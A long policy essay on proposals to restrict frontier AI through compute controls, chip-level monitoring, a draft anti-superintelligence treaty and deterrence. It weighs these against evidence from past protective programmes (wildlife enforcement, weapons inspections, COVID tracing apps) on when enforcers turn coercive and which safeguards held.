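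Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further. In September he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to slow the rate at which they improve their models, so that work on preventing harm could keep up. On 30 November he outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter essay, explains how its five parts would work:

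- Developers would assess the risks of each frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, not just when they sell it.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would check models for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and the government could block an internal training run as well as a release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, much as bank examiners do.
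- A "speed limit" would slow companies down in using each new AI model to build the next one.
- A qualified agency would hold back any model that passed a capability threshold without matching safety and security.

In September Amodei also considered capping the compute that companies spend on research into stronger models. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. Compute still matters to his approach. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's proposals from June 2026 apply only to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and pass a financial test.

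Anthropic has quickly expanded the powers it wants the government to have. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked for authority to block the deployment of dangerous models and warned against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power". By November, Amodei wanted the government to have authority over training too. A sensible reason for the change is that a company can lose control of a model, or have it stolen, before any customer uses it. But Parekh describes the result as close to a licence to train, and an agency could use this power even without an imminent danger. As a safeguard, Amodei proposes a defined administrative process to prevent officials from making arbitrary decisions in secret.

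Anthropic has itself adopted an experimental version of the speed limit. It will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on stronger ones. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.

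*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan was received coolly outside Anthropic. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had already asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. This suspicion is healthy, but a rule that applies first to the most capable models would restrict Anthropic before most of its competitors. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz worries instead that Anthropic's own safety standards are "woefully inadequate", though he supports Amodei's wish to let states pass stricter laws and to keep companies liable for harm.

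Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay the same day. They called for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, but Parekh notes that they gave the government no role and proposed no enforcement.

### Chips that enforce agreed limits

An agency can block a training run only if it knows the run is happening. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building monitoring into the chips. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work. The second part of the study, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), describes a "guarantee processor", which monitors an AI chip's activity and checks it against a set of rules, and a secure enclosure, which protects the hardware from tampering.

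Suppose the United States and China agreed that no training run could exceed 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A simple version might work like this:

1. The guarantee processors count the operations that all the chips in a cluster perform during the run.
2. If the total reaches the limit, they refuse to let the run continue.
3. The developer can give the other country a signed statement that the run stayed within the limit. The statement doesn't contain the model, the code or the training data.

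The argument that such chips would not enable general surveillance depends on this last step. A developer could prove that it kept a rule without revealing how it builds its models, and a foreign government would learn only whether the rule was kept. The hardware and software would be open source, so outsiders could check that the processor did nothing else. The proposal also covers only specialised chips in large data centres, not phones or home computers. Decentralised contact tracing protected people in much the same way, by keeping the revealing data off central servers.

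The main weakness of this protection is that it is "flexible". The designers want to be able to update the rules because both AI and the needs of governments change. A later government could therefore demand an update that reports which customers run which models. Open-source code would make the change visible but would not stop it. Much depends on who has to approve an update. Requiring the consent of two rival governments and the chip's owner would make quiet function creep very difficult, but it would also make it very difficult to fix an urgent security flaw.

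Nvidia's foreign customers fear chips that halt on command, and a clause in the Chip Security Act would forbid them. Mowshowitz says Amodei supports that bill, but the bill would require only a way to tell where a chip is, whereas a halting mechanism would control what the chip does.

### The draft agreement against superintelligence

The most detailed plan for a worldwide halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty with a commentary on each article. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The halt would last until researchers knew how to build such a system safely, which could take decades.

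The draft sorts training runs by size:

- **Above 10<sup>24</sup> operations**, training is illegal, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
- **Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>**, a developer must give inspectors access to its code and data and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both consent in writing before the run starts.
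- **Below 10<sup>22</sup>**, anyone may train a model without reporting it.

A separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> operations applies to further training of existing models. The main limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of New York's. It would have banned DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train.

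To enforce these limits, governments would bring nearly all AI chips into monitored sites. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a declared facility. Countries would have 120 days to find and register these clusters and would need approval before moving any chips. Companies could still own their data centres, and the owner of a small cluster could use it remotely after moving it.

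The figure of 16 comes from the same arithmetic used to size any training run. At 50% of their peak speed in a common low-precision format, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second. They would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore run small experiments but not easily train a banned model.

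This holds only as long as training doesn't become more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a model that once took 10<sup>24</sup> operations would take about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> (10<sup>24</sup> ÷ 3<sup>5</sup>), and a single H100 could train it in seven weeks. Governments would then have to monitor ever smaller computers, but Scher and colleagues don't want them to monitor home computers.

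The draft would restrict research that makes training more efficient. The restrictions cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and more efficient chips. An international office would classify each kind of restricted research as controlled or prohibited, and countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, place auditors in some organisations and track where former AI researchers work.

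Restricting research would mean monitoring scientists rather than the owners of home computers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and believe that only hundreds of people are critical to the most advanced work. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. A rule that at first covers hundreds of people could later cover many more, since officials may change the boundary of restricted research as the science develops.

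Power over the agreement would be very concentrated. A council initially consisting of the United States and China could appoint and dismiss the director-general, and each country could veto the technical staff's decisions. The director-general could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This time limit is a good safeguard. The power of dismissal is less reassuring given José Bustani's removal as head of the OPCW, which at least required a vote by its members.

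### Provisions against states that refuse

Countries that stayed out of the agreement would lose access to AI chips and to the machines that make them. Members could also stop them from renting chips remotely or using AI models online. If a country or group tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions. After that they could use "other means at their disposal to disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. The phrase is broad enough to include sabotage and air strikes. Scher and colleagues compare such action with past interventions against countries that broke arms control agreements.

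The first article commits members to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" against such projects in countries that have not joined, so a government could face action under a treaty it never signed. Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that a single superintelligence anywhere would endanger everyone, which makes the usual right to stay out of a treaty hard to respect. The draft does require a process for settling disputes, to reduce unnecessary use of what it calls "Protective Actions".

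Members could also face force. The draft would gather chips into fewer sites partly so that other countries could disable them more easily if a member persistently broke the rules. It also permits remote switches that would let the council turn off chips whose use it could not verify. The commentary decides against requiring data centres to be kept away from cities, partly because others could probably shut them down "without much collateral damage". That is plausible if they used a switch or cut a power line, but much less so if they used a missile.

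Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for any of this. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the harsher provisions later.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Governments might also restrain one another without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a country close to superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival whether it kept control of the system or lost it, so rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

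*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how the sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or chip factories. Its historical examples include the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme. Ideally, each government would restrain its own developers for fear of sabotage by a rival, so no attacks would be needed.

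MAIM requires no inspectors, no new law and no agreement on how dangerous AI is. It also provides no procedure for an accused country to show that it has done nothing wrong. Each government would judge its rival's intentions from its own intelligence, without inspectors like those who at least reported publicly in March 2003 what they had and had not found in Iraq.

Stable deterrence would require each side to see the other's projects clearly and be able to sabotage them, and better security could undermine both conditions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising alternative to a race, but warns that if projects became resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, countries could threaten only missile strikes. A company that protected its models well against theft could therefore make war more likely. Chips that let countries verify each other's training runs would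 help, since a government that can check a rival's claims has less reason to act on a guess.

### Whether control of compute could make tyranny permanent

Most of the dispute over these proposals is about the harsher ones. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* argues against strict control of the world's compute. Its author, who publishes as thedavidsj, reports having played a leading role in advising the US government on AI chip export controls, so the argument is not against all chip regulation.

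The argument is that whoever ran a system of strict compute control would be very powerful, because the system would require severe enforcement and compute is one of the most important resources in the world. They could use their power to stay in control permanently. The danger is greater at a time when democracies are already weakening. thedavidsj adds that a permanent tyranny could be worse than extinction, because it could contain vast suffering.

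thedavidsj thinks strict controls on AI chips would be more intrusive than controls on uranium, which supporters often cite as something governments already control without oppressing anybody. Uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can watch a power station without watching the people who use its electricity. AI chips have countless legitimate uses, so controlling them strictly would mean intruding on everyone who relies on them. thedavidsj spent months looking for a technical way to stop only the dangerous uses and leave nearly all the others private, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

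Scher and colleagues describe a way to separate one dangerous use of compute, large-scale training, from most ordinary ones. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Inspectors could therefore prevent large-scale training by limiting the cables in a data centre, without reading what any customer typed.

A treaty that restricts training but not the use of existing models works only if that use is safe. Scher and colleagues thought it was in August 2025, when the models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. They warned that controls on running models would have to be more invasive. Models now do a growing share of the leading companies' research, which is why Amodei wants a speed limit on that use. A treaty written today would have to include monitoring of what people do with existing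 models, and the privacy objection to such monitoring is much stronger.

Scher and colleagues argue that the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny than a halt would. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, they expect between one and ten people to control the most powerful technology in history. They argue that a halt would prevent this and give societies time to build institutions that could handle the technology. They suggest limiting the new authorities through multilateral control, narrow legal powers and transparency.

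They also point out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and inspects nuclear plants. That is a precedent for the powers, but it offers little reassurance about how officials would use them. The reply also doesn't address what the two governments in charge might do. They would know where nearly all the world's AI chips were and be in the best position to leave the agreement and build superintelligence before anyone could stop them. Each would watch the other, which helps, but people in smaller countries would have to hope that the two never made a deal at their expense.

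In simplified form, strict control is worth the risk if

fall in extinction risk × harm of extinction > rise in tyranny risk × harm of permanent tyranny

If extinction and permanent tyranny are equally bad, controls that cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 3% are justified if they raise the risk of permanent tyranny by less than seven percentage points. Scher and colleagues believe that their agreement would lower both risks. thedavidsj thinks strict controls would probably create more risk than they removed. Neither side has measured either risk, and the 10% is a judgement that experts dispute. A 10% chance of extinction would justify a great deal of intrusion, but the case for a particular system of control also needs some estimate of what that system might do.

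The argument for acting early is more persuasive. If training keeps getting cheaper, governments that wait will have to watch far more people to achieve the same result. They would also have to deal with models that are already dangerous to run. Imposing a few rules on a small number of companies now could well prevent a panicked crackdown later. But early rules can also make a later crackdown easier, since a government with a register of every large cluster knows where to send the police.

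The two sides disagree less about modest measures than their language of tyranny and extinction suggests. thedavidsj accepts some export controls and some duties on cloud companies to know their customers, and the argument gives little reason to oppose New York's incident reports. It is strongest against a limit of 16 chips, bans on research, and switches that two governments control.

### Objections under the US Constitution

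American courts accept that a treaty cannot authorise what the Constitution forbids, so a treaty would not settle the legal questions in the United States. The draft agreement's ban on research is the part most open to constitutional challenge, because the First Amendment protects scientific papers as speech, and a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that it also protects computer source code.

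Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. But the courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued The Progressive, a magazine that planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, and then dropped the case. A ban on publishing better AI training methods would be harder to defend, because such methods also improve harmless software.

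The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property for public use. Scher and colleagues suggest that the government could take chips on these terms and gather them into monitored sites. Leaving the chips with their owners would cost less, but a company ordered to switch off a data centre for decades would surely argue that the government had taken its property.

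Permanent inspections could be challenged as unreasonable searches. Congress addressed this problem for chemical plants by requiring either consent or a warrant. The draft agreement's commentary cites inspectors who already work full-time in American nuclear power stations and slaughterhouses. The Supreme Court has allowed inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries, so Congress might be able to treat large data centres the same way. Inspections without a warrant would be harder to justify at a university laboratory with 20 chips, and harder still if the inspector worked for the Chinese government and could forbid the experiment.

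## Conditions under which protective bodies turned to coercion

Past protective programmes provide some evidence on whether officials who control AI chips would misuse that control. The table below compares eleven such programmes on seven conditions that might push a protective body towards coercion. "Yes" means the condition was present.

| Case | Harm called urgent and irreversible | Army, police or spies supply staff, money or data | No vote, court or complaint route | Enforcers immune | Many people watched, not a few sites | Success counted in arrests or seizures | No end date | Result |
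|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruger | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Rangers shot dead perhaps 150 to 200 suspects from 2010 to 2015 |
| Kaziranga | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Guards shot dead 106 people in 20 years |
| Salonga | Unclear | Yes | Yes | In practice | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Investigators found regular torture |
| Chitwan | Yes | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Rhinos recovered; a man died after soldiers detained him |
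| UNSCOM in Iraq | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | The United States used inspections to spy |
| Chemical weapons inspections | No | No | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | No known abuse by inspectors |
| US select agent rules | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Unclear | Yes | Some harsh prosecutions |
| COVIDSafe app | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No known misuse |
| SafeWA check-ins | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Police obtained data on more than 2,400 people |
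| Shin Bet phone tracking | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes | No | No | Mass tracking until a court limited it |
| US Commerce Department security unit | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Agents targeted staff of Chinese and Middle Eastern descent |

Several entries are debatable. For example, Kruger gets "partly" for complaint routes because the police open a file on every death, but many of the dead were Mozambicans who had no vote in South Africa.

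### Urgency and end dates

Officials called the harm urgent in eight of the eleven cases, so claims of urgency do little to distinguish the abusive programmes from the restrained ones. Such claims can still help coercion start. *The integration of conservation and security* (Duffy and Massé, 2023) describes how alarm over poaching and claims that ivory funded terrorism led donors to favour enforcement. By 2019 a British government fund against the illegal wildlife trade had backed 75 projects, of which 62 were for law enforcement and criminal justice and only six for local livelihoods.

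While seeking military aid, Kenya's president repeated a campaign group's claim that ivory paid for 40% of the military activity of Al-Shabaab, a Somali armed group. The claim later proved incorrect, according to Keith Somerville, a researcher at the Institute of Commonwealth Studies.

Australia's COVIDSafe app shows that urgency need not lead to abuse, because the government banned other uses of the data before it launched the app. The Commerce Department's security unit, however, abused its powers for about fifteen years without any particular emergency.

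The lack of an end date is an even poorer guide. Nine of the eleven programmes had none, including the chemical weapons treaty, whose inspectors have no known record of abuse. An end date also achieves little if nobody uses it to reconsider the power. In 2003 the House of Lords debated whether Britain should keep the power to detain foreign terrorist suspects indefinitely. Only four Lords spoke, including the minister who had proposed the renewal, according to the University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses*. France ended its 2015 state of emergency only after a law had made the main emergency powers permanent.

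### Soldiers, police and intelligence agencies

Soldiers, police and intelligence officers had little part in COVIDSafe or the chemical weapons inspections, the only two cases with no known abuse. No other condition matches the pattern of known abuse so closely. But the match is partly circular, because coercion consists largely of searching, arresting and shooting people, which are jobs for police and soldiers.

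Military involvement coincided with terrible abuse at Liwonde, a park in Malawi where former South African soldiers trained the rangers. Somerville cites research by Rosaleen Duffy that implicated park staff in 300 murders and 250 rapes between 1998 and 2000. Soldiers have guarded Chitwan since the 1970s and no comparable abuse has come to light there, although their record is not clean either.

A randomised trial in Cali, Colombia, provides better evidence, though from a city rather than a park. In 2019 the army patrolled crime hot spots there on weeknights, concentrating on 214 randomly chosen blocks. *Little evidence that military policing reduces crime or improves human security* (Blair and Weintraub 2023) found little or no sign that crime fell during the patrols. It also found little evidence of abuse by soldiers. In one survey of 2,085 people, 10 reported abuse by soldiers and 72 reported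 abuse by police officers. Reports of police abuse were more common on the patrolled blocks, possibly because Colombian soldiers can detain people but have to leave arrests to the police.

The Cali result is evidence that soldiers don't always behave worse than police. But the programme was short, and civilian monitors accompanied the soldiers, who may have behaved better because of it. Few rangers in the Congo Basin have monitors with them. The patrols also reduced residents' commitment to democracy and the rule of law, according to the Watson Institute's *Mano dura*.

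Security agencies can also do harm without violence, because they have other uses for the information protective bodies collect. American intelligence wanted to know who guarded Saddam Hussein, and detectives in Western Australia wanted witnesses to a murder. A health department or a weapons inspectorate has much less to gain from such information.

### Courts, complaints and immunity

Courts and complaint routes seem to affect how long abuse lasts more than whether it starts. Western Australia had an auditor, a parliament and a free press, and its police still obtained the check-in data. But once the government introduced a bill to stop them, parliament passed it in two days. In Salonga, where villagers had almost nowhere to complain, rangers convicted of looting were still working for the park two years later.

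Coercion is probably also more likely when the people harmed cannot vote in the country responsible, because its politicians lose no votes by angering them. Botswana's army has often shot unarmed fishermen near the border after mistaking them for poachers, according to Somerville, and the dead have usually been Zambians, Namibians or Zimbabweans.

Protective bodies do not always abuse their powers when there is no way to appeal against them. Iraq had no court to turn to when UNMOVIC arrived in 2002, but the body's head, Hans Blix, still refused to pass intelligence to governments. His restraint depended heavily on his own judgement and on the scandal that had ended UNSCOM.

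A much larger comparison also suggests that courts matter. Hill and Jones (2014), in *Predicting Government Violence to Improve Theory and Practice*, tested how well features of a country predict whether its government tortures, kills or imprisons people for political reasons. They shuffled the data on one feature at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. Independent judges and a constitutional right to a fair trial were among the most useful predictors.

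Hill and Jones interpret this result cautiously. Democracy also predicted abuse well, but they point out that a government that kills many opponents would not count as a democracy for long. Prediction also does not prove cause. When they added economic sanctions to the analysis, sanctions were one of the best predictors of abuse, but governments often impose sanctions on a country because it is abusive.

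The effect of immunity from prosecution is harder to assess. Rangers at Kaziranga had immunity and killed many people, but Kruger's rangers shot even more without it. Chemical weapons inspectors have legal immunity, which their director-general can waive, and have no known record of abuse.

Guards at Kaziranga were shooting people long before the state's 2010 notification, which also counts against the view that immunity caused the killings there. Campaigners quoted by SabrangIndia cite a 2014 forest department report showing that hundreds of alleged poachers had died in encounters over the years. No staff member died in an encounter between 1985 and June 2014, a period that mostly preceded the notification. Such one-sided figures make it hard to believe that all the dead were killed in gunfights.

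Indian governments evidently think immunity helps. The Morung Express' *To curb poaching, Kaziranga staff can use firearms sans sanction* reports that the environment minister listed immunity among the steps taken to protect rhinos. Down To Earth's *Unless misused, the move will now give forest staff protection from arrest* reports that Odisha gave its forest staff similar protection in July 2023 to spare them "vexatious criminal proceedings". A guard who fires in self-defence does have reason to fear a malicious case.

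### Who is watched and what counts as success

When the protected thing is spread over a large area, most of the people enforcers meet are innocent. A ranger looking for poachers may stop anyone in the forest, and in Salonga many of those people had come to fish. A chemical weapons inspector, by contrast, visits a factory on a list.

This makes mistakes more likely but does not make abuse inevitable. Millions of Australians installed COVIDSafe, and no misuse is known. In Namibia, rural communities manage wildlife through local conservancies, which Somerville counts among the successes against poaching. UNSCOM is a different kind of exception. It mostly inspected identifiable sites, yet the United States still exploited it to spy, mainly on Saddam Hussein's guards and officers rather than on villagers.

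Colombia's war with left-wing guerrillas is the strongest example of the danger of measuring success by arrests or kills. Between 2003 and 2008 the government rewarded soldiers for killing guerrillas, and some units murdered civilians and passed them off as fighters. The UN's human rights office says as many as 5,000 people may have died this way.

Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues (2020), in *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives*, compared Colombian municipalities from 2000 to 2010. Murders of civilians rose more where local courts were weak and where colonels commanded more brigades. Colonels had more to gain from a high body count than generals did, because promotion to general was difficult. Security did not discernibly improve in places with more colonels in command, and the courts there got worse.

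These municipalities had followed similar paths before the rewards began, and the differences between them disappeared after the press exposed the killings in 2008. But Acemoglu and colleagues do not claim to have proved that the rewards caused the murders.

WWF's bonuses for seized goods in Cameroon created a milder version of the same problem. None of the eleven cases is a clear example of a body that rewarded arrests or seizures and avoided abuse, but that may only be because few of these bodies have published how they reward staff.

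### Which conditions seem to matter most

Security forces appear most dangerous when their members gain from arrests or kills and their targets have nowhere to complain. Colombia's army met both conditions where courts were weakest. Urgency and open-ended powers seem less important, since bodies that act with restraint often have them too. Immunity probably matters mainly as one of several ways to keep a case from reaching an independent judge.

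This ranking is tentative because it rests on only eleven cases. Seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 128 ways, so the table leaves out nearly all the combinations. The conditions also tend to occur together. Remote parks often have armed patrols, scattered residents and no nearby court, so nobody can tell from Salonga alone which of these caused the harm.

Some abuse that looks like a result of militarisation may have come from the conflict that led to it. Governments send soldiers to places that are already violent, and poachers and militias endanger rangers. Somerville reports that more than 1,000 rangers around the world died in the line of duty between 2006 and 2016.

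The worst problem is that the cases came to be known because of the coercion. Geddes, in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, explains why studying only places where the outcome occurred can mislead researchers. Someone who examines ten abusive parks and finds armed rangers in all of them has learned little about what causes abuse, because parks without abuse may have armed rangers too. Geddes retested three well-known political studies on cases chosen without regard to the outcome, and the conclusions changed each time.

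Project Expedite Justice, for example, examined ten selected protected areas and concluded that human rights violations there were "systematic". That may well be true of those ten, but it doesn't show how common abuse is in other parks. Duffy and Massé, strong critics of militarised conservation, acknowledge that some protected areas reduce violence and make local people safer.

The table has the same fault. It includes Kaziranga and Salonga because journalists and investigators exposed what happened there, whereas a fisheries inspectorate that treats boat crews well for forty years rarely attracts press coverage. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias, discusses another danger, that extreme cases can lead researchers to needlessly complicated explanations.

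Evidence on protective bodies can also be biased. Dawson, Coolsaet and colleagues (2024) reviewed 662 studies of conservation sites in 102 countries and found signs that reported ecological results were biased where researchers lacked independence. A body with no known abuses may also have some that nobody has found yet. UNSCOM, for example, would have had a better reputation if its record had ended in 1997.

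### Three forms of compute enforcement

The same conditions can be applied to three ways of controlling AI through compute: reporting by large developers, tracking exported chips, and a global cap on training combined with limits on research.

| Condition | Reporting by large developers | Tracking of exported chips | Global training cap with research limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm called urgent and irreversible | Partly | Yes | Yes |
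| Army, police or spies supply staff, money or data | No | Yes | Yes |
| No vote, court or complaint route | No | Partly | Yes, for most countries |
| Enforcers immune | No | No | Unclear |
| Many people watched, not a few sites | No | Partly | Yes, because of the research limits |
| Success counted in arrests or seizures | No | Partly | Unclear |
| No end date | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Reporting laws such as New York's most resemble the declarations that chemical plants make. The laws cover a few companies that have lawyers, and the state attorney general has to follow ordinary legal procedure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that rules based on compute place little burden on the industry because only a few companies can carry out the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year. Such a law is more likely to be too weak than oppressive.

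Export tracking has more of the warning signs. The Bureau of Industry and Security has armed agents and uses intelligence reports. Foreign buyers cannot vote in American elections, and export rules are exempt from the usual court review. Nobody knows how many chips smugglers move, so officials who need to show results will be tempted to report prosecutions and seized servers, which are easy to count.

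*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that checking what chips are doing often requires locating them first, but suggests that strong mechanisms built into the chips could one day remove that need. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that officials could also use hardware controls to watch legitimate research, hold back commercial competitors or deny computing power for political reasons.

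The proposed global cap has nearly all the warning signs. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, intelligence agencies and police would help find the world's existing chips. The halt would have no fixed end date, so someone would have to decide when researchers had learned enough for governments to lift it.

The treaty's research limits would bring individuals under surveillance. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could support such limits. Some are mild, such as secure channels and rewards for whistleblowers. Others include lie-detector tests, sting operations and monitoring software on researchers' work devices, which outside inspectors would oversee. Scher thinks there are probably tens of thousands of relevant researchers.

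Scher warns that bad actors could use some of these measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. One suggestion is that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, should approve searches. That would give researchers some of the protection that villagers near Salonga lacked.

Better technology could also reduce the need to watch people, but it isn't ready. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as counters that measure a chip's work, are the least mature. A treaty signed soon would therefore depend heavily on inspectors, interviews and informants.

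### Why the number of data centres matters

A few large data centres are easier to govern with restraint than many small ones. Inspectors can agree in advance with each owner which rooms they may enter and what they may copy, and the owner can afford to challenge them if they break the agreement. They can also leave people with a single computer alone. The chemical weapons treaty similarly uses thresholds to exempt small plants.

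This advantage depends on training remaining expensive. As training gets cheaper, regulators have to monitor ever smaller clusters to keep the same control, and the change may come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of progress at once.

Far more organisations own small clusters than large ones, so each reduction in the monitoring threshold would bring in universities, hospitals and small businesses. Even careful officials would then make more mistakes, and most of the additional people they watched would have no legal department. If officials wrongly suspect one person in a thousand, they will falsely suspect about five people when watching 5,000, and about 5,000 when watching 5 million.

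The strongest argument for the draft treaty's limits on research is that governments would watch tens of thousands of specialists now to avoid watching millions of ordinary people later. That could be worthwhile, but the specialists would bear the whole burden, and officials might still have to watch the others if methods that needed less computing power appeared despite the limits.

### Where the analogy with parks and inspectors may fail

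The deaths in Kruger and Kaziranga are poor evidence about chip tracking. Rangers kill suspects partly because they meet armed strangers in the dark, whereas an official who finds an undeclared chip can unplug it. SafeWA and UNSCOM are closer comparisons, because the main problem in both was how information was used.

The objection is weaker for a global cap, since limits on research apply to people. This could change as AI systems do more of the research. Scher notes that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring humans. But a person often gives the AI system its instructions, and checking the system's work may involve reading what that person wrote.

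The main regulated companies are also rich and well represented, whereas the Batwa waited years for a court date. Nvidia can hire former officials, sue the government and speak to the president, so industry may well have too much influence over the rules rather than too little. The treatment of forest villagers is therefore a poor basis for predicting how a government will treat a company of that size.

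This objection is convincing for reporting laws. It is less reassuring for a university laboratory, a small foreign cloud company or an engineer with Chinese relatives, who may face the same rules with less legal help. *The Open-Weight Paradox* adds that enforcement technology controlled by one company or country could strengthen the firms that are already dominant.

Supporters of strict controls can also object that the stakes are not comparable. If Kruger's rangers fail, South Africa loses rhinos, but if advanced AI could kill everyone, a single failure of enforcement would be far worse than any abuse in the table. On that view, Syria's hidden chemical weapons are a more important lesson than Kaziranga's shootings. A greater threat can justify accepting a greater risk of abuse, but it doesn't make the abuse less likely or show that the harsher method would work.

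The analogy might also be too reassuring. Past enforcers needed a lot of staff, which limited how many people they could watch. With capable AI, a small team could read the code and messages of every researcher on a list. Scher suggests that automated review could protect privacy, because software could pass on only the relevant findings and no person would read the rest. But the Commerce Department's security unit closed after more than two dozen whistleblowers described its conduct, and an agency that relied on software would have fewer people who could report what it was doing.

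## Which safeguards held

Nearly every programme described so far had some rule against abuse, but few were ever tested by an official with both the power and a reason to break them. The table ranks nine kinds of safeguard by how they performed in such tests. The order in the middle of the ranking is a judgement, because most entries rest on one or two cases.

| Safeguard | Main test | Result | Cost to the mission |
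|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Never collecting the data | Police in Mainz wanted restaurant guests' names | Held: Germany's official app had no list to give | Health workers could not ring contacts |
| 2. Criminal penalties for other uses | Australia's COVIDSafe app | Held, under light pressure | None known |
| 3. Reducing the reward for breaking the rule | Dehorning near Kruger | Cut poaching; effect on shootings unknown | Some poachers still killed for stumps |
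| 4. Warrants and courts | Police requests in Victoria; phone tracking in Israel | Prevented misuse in Victoria; came late in Israel | Delay |
| 5. Separating inspectors from intelligence services | UNMOVIC in Iraq | Held for less than four months | Little, since most tips were poor |
| 6. Managed access | Chemical weapons inspections | Held at factories; never tested in a challenge inspection | Little known |
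| 7. End dates | Singapore, Israel and Britain | Mixed | The power may lapse too soon |
| 8. Investigations and donor pressure | Salonga | Exposed abuse afterwards | Innocent rangers lost pay |
| 9. Training and codes of conduct | Salonga | No evidence of prevention | Small |

### Data that nobody collected

Mainz is the closest thing to a fair comparison, because Germany had two tracing systems, Luca and the official app, when police there looked for witnesses. The Local's *German police under fire for using Covid tracing app to find witnesses* (2022) notes that strict data protection laws covered Luca's records. The police still got them, apparently by faking an infection at the restaurant, according to 9to5Mac's *Contact tracing app data misused by police* (2022). No demand for data from the official app has become public, so that app was not directly tested, but it had no list of guests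 for the police to obtain.

This protection gave health workers less information, but apparently kept most of the benefit. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* estimates that an app of the same design prevented about a million cases and 9,600 deaths (range 4,600 to 13,000) in its first year. A central system might have prevented more. Still, even by the low estimate, the app saved thousands of lives without telling the government who met whom.

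DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022) reports that politicians warned that police misuse of the Luca app would help groups opposed to all pandemic restrictions.

### Criminal penalties, warrants and courts

A legal ban can fail, as it did in Mainz. Australia's tougher law on COVIDSafe seems to have held, but detectives had little to gain from an app that so few infected people used.

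SafeWA's check-in records were far more useful to the police, and Western Australia banned access to them only after officers had obtained some.

A warrant requirement also applies before any harm is done, whereas a lawsuit usually comes afterward. Victoria's health department turned down three police requests because they came without a warrant. Israelis lived with mass phone tracking for almost a year before their Supreme Court restricted it, and Carol Anne Bond waited seven years for her ruling. Requiring police to seek permission does not guarantee that data stays private, since some of their applications for SafeWA data succeeded.

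### Limits on inspectors

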